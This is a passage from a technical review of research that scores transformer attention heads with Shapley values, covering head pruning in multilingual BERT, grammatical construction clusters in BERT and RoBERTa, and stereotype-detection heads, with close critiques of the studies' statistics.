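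| Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| Average | 5.7 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

Pruning by Shapley value raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average, with gains ranging from 0.37 points in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese. The gain was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 languages. Gradient pruning raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and random pruning lowered it by 3.5.

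The average gap between Shapley and gradient pruning was about 1.1 points, and the two methods tied in Chinese and Hindi. Held and Yang report whether each pruned model differs significantly from the unpruned one, but they report no test comparing the two pruned models. In their tests, a gain of 1.0 points was usually significant and a gain of 0.9 was not. By that rough standard, the gap between the two methods would be too small to be significant in 8 of the 15 languages. Greek has the largest gap, 3.5 points, mostly because gradient pruning made the model worse in that language.

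Shapley pruning never did worse than gradient pruning. The 15 results are weaker evidence than 15 separate experiments would be, because they all come from the same fine-tuned model and from translations of the same sentences.

The gradient score was also not designed to find harmful heads. It has no sign, so pruning by it keeps the most harmful ones. Removing the heads with the lowest gradient scores should leave accuracy roughly unchanged, and in most languages it did. The experiment shows that a signed score is better at finding harmful heads, but a signed gradient or a leave-one-out score might have found the same ones with far less computation. Without such a baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from averaging over coalitions.

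### Results on part-of-speech tagging

In seven of the 13 languages, no head had a negative value, so pruning removed nothing. Accuracy stayed at 95.7% in English, 90.9% in Bulgarian, 89.8% in Spanish, 88.8% in German, 88.2% in Russian, 78.7% in Turkish and 66.3% in Vietnamese. Accuracy improved significantly in the other six.

| Language | Heads removed | Unpruned | Random | Gradient | Shapley |
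|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Greek | 4 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.8 |
| French | 2 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 82.6 |
| Hindi | 2 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 75.6 |
| Urdu | 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

The average gain in these six languages was 3.4 points, but without Chinese it was 1.6, about the same as on XNLI. Pruning by Shapley value raised Chinese accuracy by 12.4 points, but removing 18 heads at random also raised it significantly, by 5.1 points. Held and Yang write that random pruning is ineffectual or harmful in both tasks, but in Chinese it helped. Perhaps much of what the heads learned from tagging English lowers accuracy in Chinese, so that removing almost any of them helps. Even so, the gain from pruning by Shapley value was more than twice the gain from random pruning.

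### Removing more and more heads

Held and Yang also tested the scores as full rankings by removing heads from lowest score to highest and plotting XNLI accuracy against the number removed. A good ranking keeps this pruning curve high for as long as possible. Their accelerated Shapley estimate, with truncation and early stopping, had the following advantages in percentage points.

| Compared with | Average over all levels | At 44% of capacity |
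|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | +0.6 | +12.2 |
| Shapley values from plain permutation sampling | +1.6 | +15.1 |
| Random order | +5.8 | +20.9 |

When heads were pruned by Shapley value, accuracy stayed above that of the unpruned model for the first six removals, which no other ranking achieved. The largest gap came at 44% of capacity, when about 63 heads remained. Pruning by gradient score gave higher accuracy once more than 80% of the heads had been removed, but by then neither model did much better than the one third expected from guessing.

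The 12.2-point gap is much less representative than the 0.6-point average. A gap of that size over a twentieth of the curve would alone produce an average of 0.6, so the two rankings must have been about equal on average over the rest of the curve. Large, narrow gaps can appear wherever accuracy is falling steeply. If one ranking delays the collapse by a few heads, it looks far better until its accuracy collapses too.

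The comparison with plain permutation sampling is more surprising, because plain sampling is unbiased and the accelerated estimate is not. The accelerated estimate beat the gradient score by 0.6 points and plain sampling by 1.6, so plain sampling was 1 point behind the gradient score. At 44% of capacity, it was 2.9 points behind.

The untruncated estimates may have been noisier, or truncation may suit pruning better because pruning starts with the large coalitions that the truncated estimate samples. The second explanation would also fit the poor result beyond 80%, where the coalitions are smaller than any the truncated estimate sampled. In either case, the better ranking came from a biased estimate of the Shapley value.

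### Are the harmful heads specific to a language?

Because the rankings of heads on XNLI were so similar in every language but Swahili, the English values worked well for other languages. Pruning with them in every language gave an average gain of 1.59 points, the same as using each language's own values. German and Urdu did better with the English values, five languages did worse, and eight, including English, had the same accuracy.

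Some of these ties are odd. In Arabic, Bulgarian, Spanish, French, Hindi and Russian, pruning by the language's own values removed five to seven heads, while only four heads have negative English values. Yet in each language, pruning by either set of values gave the same accuracy to a tenth of a point. The additional heads may have had almost no effect, or one of the published tables may contain a copying error.

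Because the English values work well for other languages, a user needs no labelled data in the target language. But this weakens the case for interference. If the same four heads are harmful in English and in nearly every other language, they may be harmful in this fine-tuned model for reasons other than interference between languages. English gained a full point from removing them. Held and Yang note that Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2019 that removing heads sometimes improved BERT, which for English tasks has no other languages to interfere. Fine-tuning an English-only encoder on the same data and pruning its negative heads would help separate the two explanations.

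The tagging results fit the interference hypothesis better. No head had a negative value in English, the language of the training data, so there were no heads to prune based on the English values. But some heads were harmful in six other languages.

The best candidate for a language-specific head on XNLI is the fifth head in layer six. It helps only in Swahili, and its Shapley value is one of the two most negative in each of the other 14 languages. Held and Yang suspect that removing this head accounts for most of the success of pruning by the English values. In one Swahili example it connected the matching parts of "Huishi" and "Ninaishi", two forms of the verb "to live", but it rarely did this in other sentences.

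To look for a more general difference, Held and Yang counted the inputs in which every token attended mainly to separator tokens. Earlier work had suggested that a head does this when the pattern it has learned does not apply. The head did this in 56% of Swahili inputs and in an average of 41% of inputs in the other languages (standard deviation 4.3 points). So it seems to be idle more often in Swahili, the only language it helps. They suggest that the head captures a rare Swahili pattern and adds noise to other languages.

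The evidence that it helps Swahili is weak. Pruning with the English values lowered Swahili accuracy by only 0.1 points. Swahili also had the least pretraining data of the 15 languages, and Held and Yang could not tell whether its unusual ranking came from the language or from the lack of data. Swahili's low accuracy might have made its ranking noisier, but Urdu's accuracy is only 2.5 points higher, and Urdu's ranking resembles those of the other languages.

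Four heads were among the top 20 in every language. The highest-ranked of them, head 9 in layer 2, linked words in one sentence to near-synonyms in the other, which helps in judging whether one sentence follows from the other. In the 2022 preprint, Held and Yang found only two such heads and singled out head 8 in layer 4, which appeared to do the same thing. The accuracies were the same in both versions, so conclusions about individual heads seem less secure than the effect of pruning.

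### Signed head scores in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated the experiment with other fine-tuning seeds or another multilingual encoder. The closest later studies use different scores to look for harmful or language-specific heads in larger models.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) searched for harmful heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained a gate between 0 and 1 for each head, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head counts as interfering if its gate closes despite the push to keep it open. With the trained gates in place, closing the gates of the most interfering heads made the correct text more likely, as Held and Yang's results would suggest.

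But the interfering heads were rarely the same from one training run to the next. Nam and colleagues trained with ten random seeds for each model on each of three tasks. Depending on the model and task, 14% to 59% of heads interfered in at least one run, and at most 1.3% did so in all ten. They conclude that a head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are active.

Evidence for language-specific heads comes from Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*. They adapted the gradient score to count only the examples in which opening a head's gate further would reduce the loss:

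$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\left|m_h \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

Here $m_h$ is the gate of head $h$, $x$ is a text in language $c$, and the last factor is 1 when the derivative is negative and 0 otherwise. A head that harms every example scores zero, the same as a useless one, so we can use the score to identify heads that help a language but not heads that harm it.

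Liu and colleagues tested for interference by switching off heads that mattered for English in Mistral-7B, which often summarised foreign-language articles in English. For Vietnamese articles, the share of summaries written in Vietnamese rose from 35% to 100%, and the quality score rose from 50.2 to 80.3. For Japanese articles, 99% of summaries were already in Japanese, and the quality score barely changed (81.48 to 81.54). The intervention therefore seems to have corrected the choice of language rather than improved the model's understanding. They do not report whether switching off random heads had a similar effect in this test.

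They also trained the gates of 14 to 20 important heads on 200 question-answering examples. Accuracy rose by about 5 points on average across three models, 4 points more than when they trained the same number of randomly chosen gates. This confirms that adjusting a few heads can improve a fixed model, although it is not pruning, since the gates can take intermediate values or amplify a head.

*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026) cites Held and Yang and studies Aya-23-8B, a model for 23 languages. Naufil switched off the heads in 12 of the later layers one at a time and asked the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some removals affected only one language, and some corrected wrong answers. But with 384 heads and only 500 questions per language, a few such differences could easily arise by chance. The study also did not test whether removing several of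 these heads together helps.

Shapley values do appear in newer pruning work, but for different games. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole layers as the players, which leaves far fewer values to estimate. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, scores heads but defines the value of a coalition by the variety of positions its heads attend to, not by the model's performance. Each head's score is

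$$\phi_i = H_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of the position that head $i$ attends to most, and $I(i;j)$ is the information it shares with head $j$ in the same layer. All these scores are positive, so they cannot single out harmful heads. The sign of the second term also contradicts the paper's own general formula, which would subtract shared information. As written, the score favours heads that duplicate others.

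Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing the same share at random raised it to about 38.0. At pruning rates up to about 12%, random removal sometimes did better. Bouchaffra did not compare this score with the gradient score or with Shapley values based on performance.

Newer architectures also make it harder to remove whole heads. In Llama-3 and Mistral, several heads share keys and values, so Sheth and colleagues used their signed leave-one-out scores to choose individual weights to remove instead. Setting a head's gate to 0 still works in these models, so a researcher could repeat Held and Yang's accuracy test on them. However, the savings in memory and computation would be smaller than one would expect from the number of closed gates.

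## What have Shapley values shown about grammar in BERT and RoBERTa?

Shapley values suggest that BERT relies on overlapping sets of heads for some related grammatical constructions, such as different kinds of sentence with "himself" or "herself". The evidence comes from a study by Fekete and Bjerva, published in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The evidence is fairly good for three groups of constructions and weak or absent for three others.

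### From sentence pairs to head scores

The sentences come from BLiMP (Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), a test of English grammar with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each set covers one construction, and the sets fall into 13 categories. The two sentences in a pair differ as little as possible, and only the first one here is grammatical:

- Raymond is selling this sketch.
- Raymond is selling this sketches.

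Fekete and Bjerva gave the encoder two sentences at a time and trained a classifier to choose the grammatical one. But first they shuffled the ungrammatical sentences within each set, so that a sentence could end up with a partner from a different pair:

- Raymond is selling this sketch.
- Rachelle had bought that chairs.

The original pair differs only in the last word, but the shuffled pair differs in nearly every word, so the classifier has to check whether "this" fits "sketch" and whether "that" fits "chairs". Shuffling doesn't remove every shortcut, though. In one set, the grammatical sentences are like "Even Suzanne has really joked around" and the ungrammatical ones have "ever" in place of "really". A classifier could solve this set by rejecting whichever sentence contains "ever".

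The task also works for pairs that differ in word order, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?". Fekete and Bjerva contrast it with causal mediation analysis, which edits the input, usually by changing a single word, and measures how much of the effect passes through one component of the model. They described studying constructions like this one with causal mediation analysis as impossible in their 2024 preprint, but as challenging in the published version.

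Fekete and Bjerva used 800 pairs from each set for training, 100 for development and 100 for estimating the Shapley values. They combined the training pairs from all 67 sets, 53,600 in total, and trained a single classifier per encoder to cover all the constructions. They trained it with a LoRA adapter instead of changing all the encoder's weights, because they wanted to measure what the encoder had learned in pretraining. They then estimated the values of the 144 heads separately for each construction, using the truncated method described earlier. These values are noisy because the evaluation sets are small.

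### Ten groups of constructions

The 144 values for a construction form a vector, which serves as a profile of the heads that help or harm it. If two constructions depend on the same heads to a similar degree, their vectors should be close together. Fekete and Bjerva scaled the vectors and grouped them with k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries to minimise the inertia, the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres:

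$$\text{inertia} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{p \in \omega_k} \lVert \mathbf{v}_p - \mathbf{c}_k \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_p$ is the vector of construction $p$, $\omega_k$ is the $k$-th cluster and $\mathbf{c}_k$ is its centre. The lowest possible inertia falls as the number of clusters $K$ rises, and it reaches zero when every construction has its own cluster. Fekete and Bjerva compared different values of $K$ and chose 10, partly because that was few enough clusters to examine closely.

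They named the clusters after the category of most of their members. Six of the ten clusters in BERT have a counterpart in RoBERTa.

| Cluster | Grammatical example | Ungrammatical counterpart | Constructions in both models' clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items (NPI) | Had Bruce ever played? | Bruce had ever played. | 5 |
| Island effects | Whose hat should Tonya wear? | Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 5 |
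| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 2 |
| Binding | Gina explains Alan fires himself. | Alan explains Gina fires himself. | 4 |
| Filler-gap | It's himself that this cashier attacked. | It's himself that attacked this cashier. | 7 |
| Wh vs "that" | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 2 |

Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that need a certain context, such as a negation or a question. Binding rules determine which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. In a filler-gap dependency, a word or phrase appears away from the position where it is normally understood, as "what" does in "what many waiters find". Island effects are limits on moving words in this way.

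Of the 67 constructions, 25 belong to matching clusters in the two models. RoBERTa also has a cluster that contains all eight constructions for determiner-noun agreement ("this sketch"). Three of the cluster's other four constructions test subject-verb agreement, which also depends on number.

Some clusters combine categories in ways that linguistic theory can explain. For example, the filler-gap cluster includes "It's himself that this cashier attacked". BLiMP classifies this sentence as binding, though it also has a displaced word. But Fekete and Bjerva looked for these explanations after seeing the clusters, and linguists could probably find something in common between many pairs of constructions. Predicting the groups in advance would have been a stricter test.

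The largest BERT cluster is harder to explain. It contains 25 constructions from nine categories, including all eight for determiner–noun agreement. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that BERT separates constructions less clearly than RoBERTa because it had less pretraining (16 GB of text, compared with RoBERTa's 160 GB).

The way k-means measures distance could also have produced this cluster. If every head has a small value for two constructions, their vectors are both near zero and so close together, even if the constructions depend on different heads. Scaling each head's values across constructions would not prevent this, but scaling every construction's vector to the same length would. Fekete and Bjerva do not specify which they did.

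Conversely, constructions can fall into different clusters even though they depend on the same head. The wh vs "that" cluster contains the sets in which "what" or "who" is correct and "that" is wrong. In two other sets, the sentence has no gap, so "that" is correct, and for both models those sets fall into the filler-gap cluster. A head that makes the classifier favour sentences with "that" would help with one kind of set and harm the other, so its Shapley values would have opposite signs and the sets would be less likely to cluster together.

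### How stable are the groups?

The result of k-means depends on where the centres start, so Fekete and Bjerva repeated the clustering 100 times for each model. They compared each new set of clusters with the reference clusters they had analysed, using a measure called purity:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k \max_j |\omega_k \cap c_j|$$

$N$ is the number of constructions, $\omega_k$ is a cluster from the new run and $c_j$ is a reference cluster. The clusters of the two runs were paired to maximise the number of shared constructions. Purity is the proportion of constructions that fall in paired clusters.

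| Clusters compared with the reference | BERT reference | RoBERTa reference |
|---|---|---|
| New runs on BERT | 0.497 | 0.532 |
| New runs on RoBERTa | 0.530 | 0.765 |
| Random clusters | 0.277 | 0.285 |

Fekete and Bjerva's statement that independent runs do not seem to differ significantly describes RoBERTa reasonably well, but not BERT. On average, only about 33 of the 67 constructions stayed in their reference clusters for BERT. When purity is rescaled so that random clusters score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, BERT scores 0.30 and RoBERTa 0.67.

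The RoBERTa clusters matched the BERT reference at least as well as new BERT runs did. The difference of 0.033 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.045), so it does not show that the RoBERTa clusters matched better. Repeating the clustering on the same BERT scores therefore changed the groups about as much as switching to RoBERTa did. Either BERT's constructions do not form ten clear groups, or the reference run was unusual.

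BERT's large cluster may cause much of this. If a new run divided its 25 constructions into three parts of similar size, only one part could count as a match, and purity would fall to 0.76 or less. Since the number of clusters is fixed, some other clusters would also have to merge, which would lower purity further. A small cluster such as the one for NPIs could be much more stable than the average. Counting how often each pair of constructions ended up together over the 100 runs would have shown which groups were reliable.

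All these runs used the same estimated Shapley values, so two complete repeats of the study would probably agree less than these figures suggest.

### Removing the top ten heads

Clusters show which constructions have similar scores. To test whether the scores matter for the model's behaviour, Fekete and Bjerva used pruning. For each construction $p$, they took the ten heads with the highest Shapley values, $T_p$, and removed them. They then measured the change in accuracy on another construction $q$:

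$$\Delta_{p \to q} = M_q(N \setminus T_p) - M_q(N)$$

$M_q$ is accuracy on construction $q$, and $N$ here is the set of all heads. If two constructions share important heads, removing the top heads for one should also lower accuracy on the other. Accuracy should therefore drop more when the two constructions belong to the same cluster.

Removing ten heads, 7% of the total, lowered accuracy by roughly 18 percentage points on average. The average loss grew almost in proportion to the number of heads removed, so accuracy on each construction does not seem to depend mainly on one or two heads.

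The table gives the results for BERT's six matching clusters. A negative $t$ statistic means that pruning did more harm within the cluster than outside it. The cluster sizes come from the published lists of members.

| BERT cluster | Constructions | $t$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPI | 7 | −4.809 | 0.000011 |
| Binding | 5 or 6 | −8.719 | less than 0.000000001 |
| Filler-gap | 9 or 10 | −4.885 | 0.000003 |
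| Quantifiers | 2 | −2.053 | 0.113 |
| Wh vs "that" | 2 | −1.855 | 0.157 |
| Island effects | 5 | 0.995 | 0.329 |

The NPI, binding and filler-gap clusters pass the test. For island effects, the difference is in the wrong direction but not significant. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that the heads for island effects may be more spread out, so removing ten has less effect.

They describe the $p$-values as adjusted for multiple tests with the Bonferroni method, which multiplies each one by the number of tests. The printed values can't include that adjustment. A $t$ of −2.053 has a $p$-value of at least 0.040 at any sample size, so with six tests the adjusted value would be at least 0.24, but the printed value is 0.113. Multiplying the printed values by six doesn't change the conclusions, because the three significant results stay well below the threshold of 0.001.

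As a check, Fekete and Bjerva repeated the test on 125 random clusters of various sizes and found a significant difference in only two. At that rate, the probability of three or more significant results among six independent clusters is less than 1 in 10,000, so arbitrary grouping of constructions is very unlikely to explain the results.

The same Shapley values determined both the clusters and the heads to remove. Constructions in one cluster have similar scores, so their top ten heads will often overlap. If removing a construction's top heads harms performance on it, removing a nearly identical set will too. The test therefore confirms that the Shapley values identify heads that matter, but it gives much less support to the claim that the model organises them by linguistic category. Repeating the test with BLiMP's 13 categories as the groups would check that claim directly.

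Some constructions may lose accuracy more easily than others, which could also affect the result. Suppose binding constructions lose a lot of accuracy whichever heads are removed. Removing the top heads of one binding construction would then reduce accuracy more within the binding cluster than outside it, even if no heads were specific to binding. Random clusters would rarely show this difference, because they mix fragile and robust constructions.

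A fair comparison would also remove the top heads of constructions outside the cluster and measure the effect on constructions inside it. In their main text, Fekete and Bjerva describe applying the cluster's own masks (the lists of heads to remove) to outside constructions, but in their appendix they refer to using masks from outside the cluster, so it is unclear which comparison produced the published figures.

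The pruning test must also have reused some pairs, because the 800, 100 and 100 pairs account for all 1,000 in each set. If it reused the pairs that produced the Shapley values, it probably overestimates the loss from removing a construction's own top heads, because some of those heads will have ranked high by chance on those sentences.

The pruning results also concern only BERT, whose clusters were the less stable. The same test on RoBERTa would have been more informative.

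### Does a construction's own mask count?

If the within-cluster results include pruning each construction with its own mask, the test favours finding a difference. Fekete and Bjerva write that they applied each mask to all other constructions, which would give only two results within a cluster of two constructions. But their appendix gives four data points for the two-construction clusters, which is the number you get if you also apply each mask to its own construction.

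The printed statistics support the second reading, in which own masks count. They fit a Welch $t$-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. For quantifiers and wh vs "that", the smaller group would have four results if own masks count and two if they don't, so the test would have at least 3 or at least 1 degrees of freedom. The printed values correspond to about 3.8 and 3.2. For island effects, five constructions give 25 results if own masks count, so the minimum is 24, and the printed values correspond to about 26. All three figures are just above the minimum for the second reading, although this does not rule out the other one.

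Including each construction's own mask can make the average loss higher within clusters than outside them, even when constructions share no heads. Suppose removing a construction's own top heads lowers its accuracy by 0.30, and removing any other construction's top heads lowers it by 0.10. The average loss is then 0.10 outside every cluster, 0.129 within a cluster of seven and 0.20 within a cluster of two, because one result in seven or one in two comes from the construction's own mask.

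We can work out how large a $t$ statistic this could produce. In a cluster of $m$ constructions, $m$ of the $m^2$ results come from own masks. Suppose each of these is lower by $D$ and nothing else varies. The average within the cluster is then lower by $D/m$, and its standard error is $D/(m\sqrt{m+1})$, so

$$|t| = \frac{D/m}{D/(m\sqrt{m+1})} = \sqrt{m+1}$$

Other variation would usually bring $t$ closer to zero. Own masks alone could therefore produce a $t$ of about −2.8 for the NPI cluster, −2.6 for binding and −3.3 for filler-gap, taking the larger of the possible sizes. The published values of −4.809, −8.719 and −4.885 are clearly further from zero, so these three clusters probably share important heads, though less than the figures imply.

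For a cluster of two, the limit is −1.7. This is close to the published −2.053 for quantifiers and −1.855 for wh vs "that", so own masks could account for most of the apparent effect in both. Excluding the own masks would leave two results per cluster, too few for a useful test.

The $t$-test also treats the results as independent, although the 49 results for NPIs come from only seven masks and seven constructions. The real $p$-values are therefore larger than the reported ones. The random clusters are a better guide, and they account for both problems if they also included results for constructions tested with their own masks.

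### Heads and syntax in decoder models

Recent work on left-to-right models, also called decoders, supports some of these groups but not others. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) studied three Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models with activation patching. This method runs the model on two nearly identical sentences, such as one with "The man knows who" and one with "The man knows that". It then copies one component's output from the first run into the second and measures how much the prediction of a later word changes.

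In Pythia 1B, the same few middle-layer heads mattered across seven filler-gap constructions, and strengthening the identified components improved accuracy on tests of grammatical acceptability. The overlap in heads agrees with BERT's filler-gap cluster, and the Pythia evidence is more direct because the method involves no trained classifier.

The NPI cluster in BERT conflicts with Kumon and Yanaka's finding that different components mattered in different NPI constructions, with no single shared mechanism. This may be because their eight constructions include conditionals and superlatives, which are not among BLiMP's NPI sets, or because a decoder handles NPIs differently from an encoder. The cluster might also reflect word detection rather than grammar. The classifier sees the whole sentence, so heads that merely detect "ever" could be useful for many of the NPI sets. In Kumon and Yanaka's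 test, the model has to predict the NPI, so the NPI is not in the input.

They also compared the same Pythia models at several stages of training. The shared filler-gap mechanism developed gradually, and a rare construction took longer to reach its final state than a common one. This fits the idea that more pretraining made RoBERTa's groups clearer. Comparing stages of the same model also isolates the effect of training better than comparing BERT with RoBERTa, which differ in more than the amount of training.

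Agreement looks more unified in decoders than in BERT and RoBERTa. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched seven models for the units that responded most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena. Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun, and between a word like "herself" and its antecedent all relied on overlapping units. RoBERTa's agreement cluster combines the first two types but not the third. BERT's large mixed cluster contains 12 constructions for number agreement, including one of the third type, so the cluster may be less random than it looks.

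Testing whether heads matter for grammar in particular is harder than testing whether they matter at all. In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) chose heads whose attention followed grammatical links. In "He sat on the chair", for example, a head might link "sat" to "chair" or directly to "on". The researchers made the chosen heads spread their attention evenly over earlier words, leaving only the weight on the first token unchanged.

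In GPT-2 XL, doing this to the 10% of heads that best followed the first kind of link lowered BLiMP accuracy by 1.35 points. Accuracy fell by 4.81 points for the second kind and by 7.11 for both sets together. All three losses were larger than with random heads. But accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 4.70, 25.17 and 32.99 points respectively. Sashida and colleagues therefore found heads that matter for grammar, but these heads matter even more for a task that requires a broad understanding of the text. Fekete and Bjerva at least try to separate grammar from broad understanding by comparing clusters.

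Grammar seems to depend on individual heads more in some tasks than in others. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), intervening on heads that link verbs to their subjects had a significantly larger effect than intervening on random heads, but only on one of two measures. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), a study of translation, found one head in Llama 3 and one in Aya Expanse that strongly influenced the grammatical structure of the output.

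By contrast, *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) found no single head that was essential for transforming one sentence structure into another. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 65% of the measured effect and attention for 35%. Fekete and Bjerva's Shapley values cover only attention heads, so if the split is similar in BERT, much of its grammatical processing happens outside their clusters.

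## Which other properties have been probed through head scores?

Researchers have also used head scores to study stereotypes and to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The main stereotype study removes heads from the model, as Fekete and Bjerva did for grammar. Two 2026 studies of correctness instead train a separate classifier on measurements of the model's heads and calculate how much the classifier relies on each head. The classifier can rely heavily on a head that the language model itself does not use.

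### Heads that help detect stereotypes

Ma and colleagues looked for the heads a model needs to recognise stereotypes. They defined a coalition's value as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the frozen encoder to detect stereotypical sentences. Their rankings of heads hardly changed between repeated runs. An earlier paper, *The Behaviors of BERT Attention Heads in Stereotype Detection* (Hajjar, 2022), studied the same kind of task with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

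The 2023 study covered BERT, RoBERTa, and the small and base versions of T5 and Flan-T5. T5 and Flan-T5 have both an encoder and a decoder, but removing decoder heads, even all of them, changed performance by less than 4%, so the main results for these models concern only encoder heads.

Three of the four datasets, StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, already existed. They consist mostly of short sentences in which a word or two carries the stereotype. For example, StereoSet labels "The chess player was Asian" as stereotypical and the same sentence with "Hispanic" as anti-stereotypical. Ma and colleagues generated the fourth dataset, ImplicitStereo, with ChatGPT and checked it by hand. It has 416 sentences that imply a stereotype about one of 17 groups and 374 that do not.

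To check the rankings, Ma and colleagues removed heads from models fine-tuned for the task, starting from either the highest or the lowest value. Stereotype detection depended mainly on the top 15% to 30% of heads, or about 22 to 43 heads in BERT. Removing heads with negative or slightly positive values made little difference. Ma and colleagues call the important heads a small subset, but Michel and colleagues could also remove many of BERT's heads on an ordinary inference task before accuracy fell sharply. Having many dispensable heads is therefore not unique to stereotype detection.

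*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports similar results for two decoders, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Its classifiers detected stereotypes with about 73% and 80% accuracy. Removing whole heads containing around 20% of the neurons studied left the classifiers unable to detect stereotypes. In GPT-2, removing about 5% of the neurons, chosen individually rather than by head, reduced accuracy to 50%.

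### Stereotypes or sentiment?

A classifier can do well on these datasets without recognising stereotypes. Ma and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite samples of 50 stereotypical sentences to reverse their sentiment or emotional tone while keeping the stereotype. Changing the sentiment flipped the fine-tuned models' predictions in 66% to 92% of cases, and changing the emotional tone flipped them in 56% to 88%. The heads with high Shapley values on the three older datasets may therefore help to detect hostile or negative language.

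ImplicitStereo was meant to fix this, and Ma and colleagues used its rankings for their later experiments. But they report the rewriting test only for the older datasets, and tone could still reveal the answer in the new one. In one pair, someone tells a Muslim who wants to be a chemist "That's an interesting choice", while the non-stereotypical version is also friendlier, calling chemistry "a fascinating career path".

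A control task could help separate stereotypes from sentiment. In their work on grammar, Ma, Wang and colleagues also ranked heads on ungrammatical or wrongly labelled examples, then gave less weight to heads that ranked high on those. This reduced false detections of grammatical relations by about 12 percentage points in both BERT and RoBERTa. A similar test for stereotypes could rank the heads on sentiment too, give less weight to those that rank high on it, and check which heads still rank high for stereotypes.

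### Does removing these heads reduce bias?

A model can recognise a stereotype without favouring it in its own predictions. Ma and colleagues tested for this with three measures from StereoSet. The stereotype score ($ss$) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score ($lms$) is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful option to a meaningless one. The third measure combines them:

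$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\, 100 - ss)}{50}$$

Removing the heads that contributed most to detection improved $icat$ at some point in all six models. In T5-base, removing 62 heads raised $icat$ by 3.09 points, brought $ss$ to within 0.11 of 50 and improved $lms$. This is the clearest evidence that the heads that help detect stereotypes also make the model favour them.

However, $icat$ can rise while a model gets worse at language modeling. A model with an $ss$ of 60 and an $lms$ of 90 scores 72, and one with an $ss$ of 50 and an $lms$ of 75 scores 75. Something similar happened in Flan-T5-base. Its highest $icat$ without harm to $lms$ came after 11 removals, but $icat$ was higher after 131 because the drop in $ss$ outweighed the damage to $lms$.

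Ma and colleagues also chose the best number of removals after measuring $icat$ along the whole curve. With up to 144 points, the best one will usually look a little better than the full model by luck. Removing heads at random would show how much of the improvement is due to luck, but they report no such test for $icat$.

Ma and colleagues' nearest substitute was to prune BERT in the order found for RoBERTa, and vice versa. Because head numbers are arbitrary, this is close to choosing heads at random within each layer. The improvements were less consistent, but $icat$ still rose above the full model's, with 29 heads removed from BERT and 37 from RoBERTa. They take this to suggest that rankings may transfer between models. It could equally mean that part of the improvement doesn't depend on which heads are removed.

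Pruning modestly weakened the models' other abilities. Each pruned model did worse on six of seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. BERT improved only on judging grammatical acceptability, by 3.3 points, and RoBERTa only on sentence similarity, by less than 0.1. Most losses were between 0.2 and 3 points, but RoBERTa lost 5.4 points on RTE, a small inference dataset. Ma and colleagues' description of the pruned models as similar or better on most tasks is generous given these results.

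Other work measures the effect on bias directly rather than through a detector. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) found that heads with a large effect on one social bias tended to have a large effect on others, except for religion. Removing a few heads might therefore reduce several biases at once. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu (2025) trained a neural network to predict a model's bias and usefulness from which heads are on, then searched for combinations with low bias and high usefulness. This reduced gender bias by up to 40%. If the only goal is a less biased model, searching for a set of heads makes more sense than scoring each head, because the effect of removing several heads may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

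### SHAP values over head features

SHAP values are Shapley values for one prediction of a trained classifier. The players are the features that the classifier receives, such as one number per attention head. In a common version, the value of a coalition is the classifier's average output when the features in the coalition keep their actual values and the rest take values from other examples:

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

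Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the example to explain, $X$ is a randomly drawn example and $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the classifier's output for $x$ and its average output. Researchers rank features by combining each feature's SHAP values over many examples.

| | Shapley head value | SHAP value of a head's feature |
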